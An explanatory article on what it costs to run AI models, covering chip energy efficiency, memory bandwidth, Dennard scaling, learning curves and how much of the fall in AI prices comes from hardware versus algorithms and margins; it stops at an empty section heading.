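# How cheap can computing and robots become? Physical limits and AI-designed hardware

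## What does it cost to run an AI model?

The money and energy needed for a machine to carry out calculations have fallen for about eighty years, since the first electronic computers. Physics sets a minimum on the energy a computer of the present kind can use, and today's chips still use far more than that. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to help engineers design chips, and some people argue that these systems could soon close much of the gap and make AI itself far cheaper to run. Similarly, if robots can build robots, the cost of physical work might fall too.

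People discussing the cost of AI often confuse three things that change at different rates. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar of hardware buys. The price of AI is what a customer pays a company for the output, and it depends on competition and profit margins as well as on chips. A new chip can use half the energy per operation and still cost more to buy. The changes are so large that people usually count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold fall is three orders of magnitude.

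### Tokens, operations and joules

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. A language model produces tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Companies usually quote prices per million tokens.

A trained model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying and adding with them. One multiplication or addition is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation (floating point is the format chips use to store these numbers, similar to scientific notation). FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The H100, the NVIDIA chip behind the first wave of large language model services, reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

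A chip's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Lower precision means less work per operation. With 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, the same H100 manages only 989 trillion FLOP/s. Developers have spent a decade lowering precision from 32 bits to 8 or 4. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds little or no room to go lower.

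Energy is measured in joules. A 60-watt light bulb uses 60 joules every second (Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*). Electricity bills use a bigger unit, the kilowatt-hour, which equals 3.6 million joules. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load, so at its top 8-bit speed it performs about 2.8 trillion operations per joule (FLOP/J). Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar of electricity pays for about 20,000 such answers.

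### How a chip produces a token

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). For each token of the answer, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with every active weight. The active weights are the ones the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total.

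Reading the weights from memory usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits (one byte) each and uses all of them for each token. They fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip can read 3.35 terabytes per second, a rate known as its memory bandwidth, so one pass through the weights takes 21 milliseconds. The 140 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user this way would produce at most 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

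The remedy is to serve many users together. After reading a weight from memory, the chip can apply it to every user's next token before reading another. In the example above, it could do the arithmetic for nearly 300 users in the time of one read. The gain is limited because the model also has to reread a record of each user's text so far (the KV cache) for every new token, and users can't share these records.

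Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works this through for a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds over the course of an answer, however many people the rack is serving. Reading each user's personal record adds only about half a millisecond. So one answer takes the rack 0.87 seconds, and 870 answers together take about 1.3 seconds. Beyond roughly 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more users no longer reduces the time per answer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this happens at 130 users.

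This is why chip makers work so hard on memory. NVIDIA's GB300, a chip from 2025, reads 8 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA lists 19.2 for its successor, Rubin, now on sale in racks under the name Vera Rubin. Memory has also become the largest part of the cost of making a chip, at 63% of component costs according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Low precision also makes reading faster, because each number takes up fewer bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a Rubin feature that stores weights in little more than 3 bits each, which would shrink the 2.8-trillion-weight model Kimi K3 from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,094. Moving data takes energy as well as time.

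### From hardware to the cost of a token

The cost of a token is the yearly cost of the machinery divided by what the machinery produces in a year:

cost per token = (yearly hardware cost + energy + building, network and staff) ÷ tokens produced per year

In the Epoch AI example, the cost per token depends heavily on how many users share the rack. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and running a GB200 at $1.84 per chip per hour, or $132 an hour for the rack. At ideal speeds, the rack would produce tokens at about $32 per million with a single user and about 6 cents per million with 870 users. When Epoch AI checked its model against 111 benchmark runs, it found that real systems achieve about 65% of the rated arithmetic speed and 30% of the rated bandwidth. This lowers a full rack's output to 400,000 tokens per second and raises the cost to about 9 cents per million.

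Software also affects the cost per token, though by a much smaller factor. SemiAnalysis measured NVIDIA's B300 chip at about 1,000 tokens per second without the main software optimisations and about 14,000 with them, on the same hardware at the same cost. Very fast replies cost the operator more per token because fewer users share each read from memory. In tests of the older model DeepSeek R1, only Rubin could serve each user 350 tokens per second. Ibarra and colleagues calculated that the cost at that speed was $4.18 per million output tokens.

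The price also includes the seller's margin. Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi K2.6, charges $4.00 per million output tokens, more than forty times the 9 cents above. Not all of the difference is profit, because the 9 cents assumes short prompts and a rack that is full day and night. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips of this generation could produce only one-fortieth as many tokens with 128,000-token prompts as with 8,000-token prompts, which would raise the cost to several dollars per million. Neither company's costs are public, but Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost, whereas OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin.

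SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists a cost of $2.31 an hour for a very large company that owns the chip and $5.00 an hour for a customer who rents one at retail. Even the owner's cost includes NVIDIA's profit, because that profit is part of the chip's purchase price, which the formula counts as "hardware cost". A buyer's hardware cost can therefore fall without any change in technology if NVIDIA accepts a smaller profit.

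### How much of the bill is energy?

An H100 bought for $40,000 and used for four years costs $10,000 a year before electricity. Running continuously at 700 watts, it uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy is about 5% of the combined cost.

The purchase price and energy use in that calculation are both rough. The price is on the high side. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and at the lower price energy's share is 7%. The energy use is too low because it counts only the chip's own 700 watts. With its share of the server, network equipment and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.37 kilowatts, nearly twice as much. Patel and Nishball priced an eight-chip H100 server, with storage and networking, at $250,000 in August 2025, or about $31,000 per chip. At that price and 1.37 kilowatts per chip, energy's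 share is 11%.

The obvious example of a chip on sale in late 2026 is NVIDIA's Rubin. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 costs $7.8 million (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*), or $108,000 per chip including its share of the rest of the rack. Spread over four years, that is about $27,000 a year. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give a similar estimate of $3.28 in capital costs per chip-hour, or just under $29,000 a year. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt data centre, so each uses 2.5 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the facility. That power costs about $1,750 a year, or 6% of the total. Operators can also run Rubin at a higher power setting that increases the rack's consumption by a fifth, which raises power's share of the total to about 7%.

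| | Hardware per year | Electricity per year | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip only ($40,000; 0.7 kW) | $10,000 | $490 | 5% |
| H100 with server, network and cooling ($31,250; 1.37 kW) | $7,800 | $960 | 11% |
| Rubin with rack and cooling ($108,000; 2.5 kW) | $27,100 | $1,750 | 6% |

The table assumes four years of continuous use at full power, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It excludes the cost of the building and staff, so energy's share of the total cost is a little smaller than shown.

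Electricity is also a small share of the cost of running a whole data centre. Epoch AI modelled a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment and estimated its total cost at $8.5 billion a year. It assumed that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, and that cooling and losses add another 14%. These figures imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Servers account for 60%.

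The yearly cost depends far more on how long the equipment lasts than on the price of electricity. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise by $4.5 billion to about $13 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.6 billion. An idle chip uses less electricity, but its owner still pays for the hardware, so idle time reduces the amount of work done by much more than it reduces the cost.

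A higher estimate comes from Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles many of these racks. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports his figures as $1.3 billion a year for electricity and six times as much for hardware depreciation, which makes energy one seventh, or 14%, of the two combined. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different electricity prices and hardware lifetimes. Liu's electricity bill implies nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site draws a steady gigawatt, and his depreciation figure spreads the $47 billion over about six years. Energy's share ranges from near 5% with cheap power and short-lived chips to near 15% with expensive power and long-lived chips.

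Most of the bill, then, is for manufactured goods, whose costs often fall in a regular pattern called a learning curve. On a learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units made so far doubles. If the first unit costs C₁, the nth costs C₁ × n⁻ᵇ, and each doubling cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If that cut is 20%, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase in total output) reduce the cost to 11% of its starting level. The formula doesn't include time, so an industry that doubles its total output every year moves down the curve much faster than one that takes a decade to do so.

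The learning curve is only an observed pattern, and shortages can keep prices from following it for years. Morgan Stanley estimates that the memory and storage in a Vera Rubin rack cost about $2 million, which is a quarter of the rack's price and several times what they cost in the previous rack. This is partly because the new rack holds more, but memory prices have also risen sharply because AI companies want more than factories can make.

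If electricity were free, a token would cost perhaps a tenth less to produce. Yet NVIDIA advertises Rubin by the tokens it produces per megawatt, and much of the debate about how cheap AI can become is about the physical limits to energy per operation. Those limits seem important to the price only if the other costs can shrink until energy is most of what remains.

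## How fast has computing hardware become cheaper and more energy-efficient?

The longest record of computing costs is William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which estimates the cost of a standard set of arithmetic operations when done by clerks by hand, on mechanical calculators, on early electronic computers and on modern PCs. Costs fell slowly until about the Second World War and steeply afterwards. By the 2000s, computers outperformed manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison.

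The best-known trend from the steep period is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies have needed ever more researchers to keep the trend going. Strictly, Moore's law is only about how many transistors fit on a chip, but for decades speed, cost and energy use improved along with the transistor count, and people came to use the name for all of these trends.

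In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per joule at full load doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. That is about 1.55× a year, 80-fold in a decade, and a trillionfold over the whole period. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala estimate that a single operation used about 100 joules in the 1940s, microjoules on early PCs, nanojoules on a Pentium III and picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on recent AI chips.

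### Why smaller transistors stopped saving so much power

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why shrinking a transistor saved energy. Switching a transistor takes roughly CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension and lower the voltage by a factor k, the capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k², so the energy per switch falls by k³. The smaller transistor also switches k times faster, so its power falls by k², the same factor as its area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold k² times as many transistors without producing more heat. With k = 1.4, a typical step between generations, a company got twice the transistors and 40% more speed for the same power.

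This is called Dennard scaling, and it ended in the mid-2000s because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it when it is off rises exponentially as its turn-on voltage is lowered. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction. By the mid-2000s, leakage had become a large part of a chip's power use, and supply voltages settled near one volt.

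At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor by a factor of k cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only k, instead of k³. With k = 1.4, the saving drops from 64% to 29%. Twice as many transistors, each using 71% of the energy, would raise the chip's power by about 40% even at the same clock speed. Chip companies responded by holding clock speeds steady. Katti and colleagues note that clocks reached 3 to 4 billion cycles a second in the early 2000s and have barely changed since. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip company AMD later found that the doubling time for efficiency at full load had lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000.

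Engineers then looked for gains elsewhere, including by doing more work in parallel. Processors went from one core to dozens. Programmers also began to run scientific and AI calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), which NVIDIA and others had designed to draw images using many simple units at once.

Another was to build circuits for one kind of task. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and reading and decoding the instruction can take more energy than the arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, which only multiply small grids of numbers. The first version did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, which spread the overhead of each instruction over far more arithmetic.

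The third change was lower precision. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, as does the number of steps in multiplying by hand. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so on most recent GPUs halving the number of bits in each number doubles the operations per second.

### NVIDIA's chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure.

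| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed, 32-bit | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |

The faster chips also cost more, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed, at 41% a year for 16-bit precision. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about nine years. Operators whose chips spend most of their time waiting for memory have therefore gained far less from new hardware than they would expect from the speed figures.

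The speed of each year's most powerful GPU grew by 69% a year at 16-bit precision, faster than the average GPU's, but its price rose by 23% a year and its power use by 9%. NVIDIA's top chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025.

All of these speeds are theoretical peaks. The prices are also uncertain, because NVIDIA rarely publishes them for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations. They didn't adjust prices for inflation, so the gain in real terms is a little larger.

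Other researchers have found slower progress because they chose different chips. In earlier studies of about 170 devices from several companies, Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this sample gives too much weight to chips that few people use. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found that the cost of computing fell by 24% a year, equivalent to a gain of about 32% in computing per dollar, but they mixed consumer and data-centre GPUs and left out Tensor Cores. Price-performance at a fixed precision has probably improved by 30% to 40% a year, and the exact figure depends on whose purchases are measured.

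### Energy per operation

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the rated power of data-centre GPUs by their peak speed to get the energy used per operation. NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, needed 14.14 joules for a trillion 16-bit operations. The A100 needed 1.28 joules in 2020, and the B200 needed 0.44 in 2024, a 32-fold improvement in eight years. The paper's fitted trend line falls by 31% a year.

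Energy per operation fell elevenfold in the first four years and threefold in the next four. Most of the early drop came with the V100 of 2017, the first GPU with Tensor Cores. NVIDIA rated it at 125 trillion operations per second and 300 watts, or 2.4 joules per trillion operations, about a sixth of what the P100 had needed a year before. From the V100 to the B200, efficiency improved by about 1.27× a year.

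Studies that begin after 2017 or look at other kinds of computer give similar rates. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of about 500 systems and studied the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by the power needed for the entire data centre, including cooling. This measure of efficiency grew 1.34× a year (90% confidence interval 1.25–1.43). Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because cooling and power conversion already wasted little. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues estimated power use from the number and type of chips where owners had not disclosed it.

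*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Green500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their measured efficiency when running Linpack, a test program that solves large systems of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The best score rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, or 1.31× a year, with little further improvement in the last few lists studied. Owners choose whether to submit their machines and tune them for this one test, so the list reflects the best systems rather than typical ones.

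| Operations per joule | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers (Koomey) | 1946–2009 | 1.55× | 1.6 years |
| Top NVIDIA GPU each year, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 1.55× | 1.6 years |
| Data-centre GPUs, 16-bit (Zheng and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 1.45× | 1.9 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019–2025 | 1.34× | 2.4 years |
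| Best Green500 system, 64-bit (Benhari and colleagues) | 2013–2023 | 1.31× | 2.6 years |

The GPU gains in the second row appear to match Koomey's law, but they partly reflect the arrival of Tensor Cores, which can happen only once, and a fall in precision. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those GPUs' 32-bit speeds in the 16-bit series. The 32-bit series has a similar problem from 2020, when it switches to NVIDIA's TF32, a Tensor Core format that keeps only 19 bits of each number. A better estimate of the recent pace at fixed precision is about 1.3× a year, which would multiply efficiency by about 14 in a decade, compared with 80 under Koomey's law.

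### How much comes from lower precision?

Zheng and colleagues fitted a second trend that rated each GPU at the lowest precision it supports. On that measure, energy per operation fell by 42% a year instead of 31%, and the price of a given speed fell by 41% instead of 30%. Over ten years, a 31% yearly fall makes operations about 40 times more energy-efficient and a 42% fall about 230 times, a nearly sixfold difference that comes from using shorter numbers.

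The gap is larger still in "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 he presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 with 16-bit numbers to 20,000 trillion on the B200 with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits the B200 reaches 2,250 trillion, 118 times the P100's speed. Most of the remaining factor of nine comes from the fourfold cut in precision and from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when enough of the weights are zero. Part of the 118-fold gain also comes from using more silicon, because a B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together and a P100 has only one.

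In a 2023 lecture, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, similarly broke down an earlier thousandfold gain that took ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to lower precision, 12.5 to instructions that each do more work, 2 to sparsity and only 2.5 to smaller transistors.

Lower precision makes AI cheaper to run if the model still works well with shorter numbers, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because few reductions remain. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave each number with a single bit. The B300, NVIDIA's top chip of 2025, already depended on low precision for its gains. It performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, well above the B200, but its 16-bit speed is still about 2,250 trillion, the same as the B200's, and its rated power is 10% higher. It therefore uses slightly more energy per 16-bit operation than the B200.

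Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that chip designers have been taking circuits away from high-precision work. NVIDIA's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has very few 64-bit units. Scientists who need 64-bit precision have seen much slower progress than AI companies, and recently none from NVIDIA's top chips.

### Capacity and efficiency

Peak speed is a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do, because of the memory constraints described above. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had risen 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. Agentic inference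 means running models that work through long tasks in many steps. It depends heavily on memory because the model has to keep rereading the long texts these tasks produce.

The ratio of the two figures suggests that each unit of 8-bit computing power came with about 1.8 times as much agentic capacity as a year earlier. That is an improvement in what the chips can do, but it doesn't show a gain in energy efficiency or price-performance, because the calculation leaves out the chips' power use and cost. Capacity also grows when companies buy more chips. A company that doubles its number of identical chips doubles its capacity, electricity use and hardware bill, so each token costs the same as before.

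Among the supercomputers studied by Pilz and colleagues, the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, in roughly equal parts from using more chips and from using faster ones. Their power needs doubled each year and their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Speed per dollar rose by only about 1.3× a year. Growth in computing power across the whole industry shouldn't be read as an equal fall in prices either. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *ai chip production* puts growth in the total stock at 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

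### Does time or production predict the cost better?

Moore's law, applied to cost, implies that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. The learning curve, also called Wright's law after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who described it in 1936, implies that costs fall depending on how much has been produced in total. The difference matters a lot if AI and robots could make chip production grow much faster, because only Wright's law implies that costs would then fall faster too.

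In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting rules, including Wright's law and Moore's law, on cost and production data for 62 technologies, among them transistors and memory chips. They fitted each rule to the early part of a data series and compared its predictions for the later part with what had happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind.

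The two did almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cost follows n⁻ᵇ, where n is total output, and output grows as eᵍᵗ, then

cost ∝ (eᵍᵗ)⁻ᵇ = e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ

and the cost falls by a constant percentage a year, just as Moore's law predicts. The data can separate the rules only when the growth of production changes sharply.

A rough calculation for AI chips shows how much forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law could differ. Epoch AI lists the A100 at $12,000 in 2022, or $38 for each trillion 16-bit operations per second. Zheng and colleagues put the B200 at $18 for the same computing power in 2025. Price-performance therefore improved by about 29% a year, while the stock of computing power grew 3.3-fold a year. If Wright's law explained all of this improvement, each doubling of the stock would have cut the price by 14%. Wright's law would then predict an improvement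 of 9% a year if the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, and 63% if it grew tenfold. Moore's law would predict 29% in both cases. These prices include NVIDIA's profit, so the cost of making the chips may have changed at a different rate.

Cheaper products sell more, so output and cost could be linked even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. To address this problem, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), they attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to the passage of time. Wartime factories differ greatly from chip plants, but the result suggests that a surge in chip production would speed up the fall in costs by less than Wright's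 law alone implies.

Neither rule gives a precise forecast. Farmer and Lafond, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount plus some random noise. They tested this on 53 technologies. In its simplest form, their formula for the variance of a forecast's error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

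where σ is the typical size of the yearly noise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term is the noise still to come. The second arises because nobody knows the true average rate, and it grows faster as the forecast goes further ahead.

If the average improvement over 18 years of data is 30% a year and the yearly noise is 20%, the central forecast for ten years ahead is a 14-fold gain, with a one-standard-deviation range of 6-fold to 30-fold. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which widens the range further. The formula also assumes that the average rate never changes, but for computing it has changed at least twice, speeding up in the 1940s and, for energy, slowing down when Dennard scaling ended.

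## How much of the fall in AI prices comes from better chips?

A dollar buys 30% to 40% more computing each year, but the price of an answer of a given quality from an AI model has fallen many times faster, so better chips can explain only part of the fall. Developers have also found ways to get the same answers with less computation, and some sellers have cut their profit margins.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

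Epoch AI published the most recent large estimate in September 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. It fell a little faster for mathematics, at 50–52% a quarter, and more slowly for game-based puzzles, at 39–43%. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fell six times as fast as computing hardware prices.

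The main example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model family could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, did so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year over that period, cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.7, and something else must explain the remaining factor of roughly 425.

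Prices fall fastest for levels of performance that models have only just reached. They fall by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price is a fall in profit, and the cost of producing an answer may have fallen much less than the price.

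An earlier Epoch AI study found an even wider range of price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. That study used the price per token. Newer "reasoning" models write out many steps of working before they answer, so an answer can cost more even if each token costs less. The later studies avoid this problem by using the price of running the whole test.

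### Splitting the decline into its causes

A group at MIT has tried to separate the causes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

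The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price when the score stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the equation mainly to models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Prices there fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

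Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with only open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Anyone can download and run these models, so several companies can sell access to the same one, and competition should keep prices close to costs. Open-weight prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. The researchers attribute the difference between this figure and the one for all models to shrinking margins.

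They then divided out the trend in hardware prices, using an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so that a dollar buys 1.43 times as much each year. What remains, about 3-fold a year, is their estimate of algorithmic efficiency, or how much the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
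|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Shrinking margins (first row ÷ second row) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithmic efficiency (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Because these factors multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total fall. For open-weight models, hardware's share is 23% on both GPQA Diamond (ln 1.43 ÷ ln 4.6) and AIME. For all models, it is 21% on GPQA Diamond and 15% on AIME, because shrinking margins account for some of the fall. If hardware improved at the same rate over the period Epoch AI studied, it contributed 14% of the 13-fold yearly fall.

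Algorithmic efficiency covers several kinds of improvement. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Better training data and faster serving software also count. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight frontier at higher scores, but these models also tend to be newer and to have other improvements, so their advantage can't all be attributed to the design.

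Gundlach and colleagues support their figure with a study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. Over two years, that is only about 1.8-fold a year, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to.

### How certain is hardware's share?

The 23% estimate is rough, partly because there were few models to measure. The 90% confidence interval for the open-weight price fall runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and from 1.9-fold to 11.3-fold on AIME. Across those ranges, hardware's share could be anything from about 15% to just over half. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the interval is so wide that it includes no fall in price.

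The result also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those on the frontier, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware improved faster than that, so the same calculation would imply that algorithms had become less efficient. The researchers argue that developers of the other models often had different goals, such as fast replies. That seems reasonable, but it means the 3-fold rate applies to the best offers on the market and not to a typical model.

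The choice of hardware trend matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues' 1.43-fold yearly gain, or 43%, is slightly above the 30% to 40% that most evidence supports. It also measures only arithmetic, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar grows only about 8% a year. Zheng and colleagues' trend, which uses each chip's lowest precision, is faster. The price of a given speed falls 41% a year, which is about a 1.7-fold yearly gain in speed per dollar. The table applies each of these trends to the 4.6-fold price fall for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond.

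| Hardware trend | Gain per dollar per year | Hardware's share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.08× | 5% | 4.3× |
| Arithmetic, lower estimate | 1.30× | 17% | 3.5× |
| Arithmetic, as Gundlach and colleagues assume | 1.43× | 23% | 3.2× |
| Arithmetic at the lowest precision available | 1.69× | 35% | 2.7× |

None of these rows is clearly the right one, because some savings depend on the chip and the software together. For example, a chip with 4-bit circuits saves money only if developers find a way to make their models work with 4-bit numbers, and those models gain much less speed on a chip without such circuits. Serving software that engineers write for one generation of chips also produces joint savings. Gundlach and colleagues count all of these joint gains as algorithmic unless they already appear in the hardware trend.

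Subsidies are harder to account for. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, noted that investors have allowed AI companies to make large losses, so falling prices may partly reflect bigger subsidies to users. Subsidies affect the trend only if their size changes. A company that goes from a 50% gross margin to selling at half its cost cuts its price fourfold without any change in technology. Over a year or two, that would lower prices more than better hardware did, though it is small next to a 725-fold fall. Looking only at open-weight models removes just part of the problem, since the companies that host them can also sell at a loss to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models offered for free.

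*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes even less to chips. It reports that GPU hardware contributed −0.9% of the fall in token prices, which would mean that chips made no difference or slightly slowed the fall. This figure is weak evidence, because the paper gives no calculation for it and relies on a price history of only 62 records compiled by hand. The paper's evidence on competition is more useful. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. Du concludes that reasoning had been expensive because of market power, not cost. R1's low price could also have been a subsidy, but better chips don't explain the gap, since no chip improved 27-fold in those few months.

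### Why do some indexes show much smaller falls?

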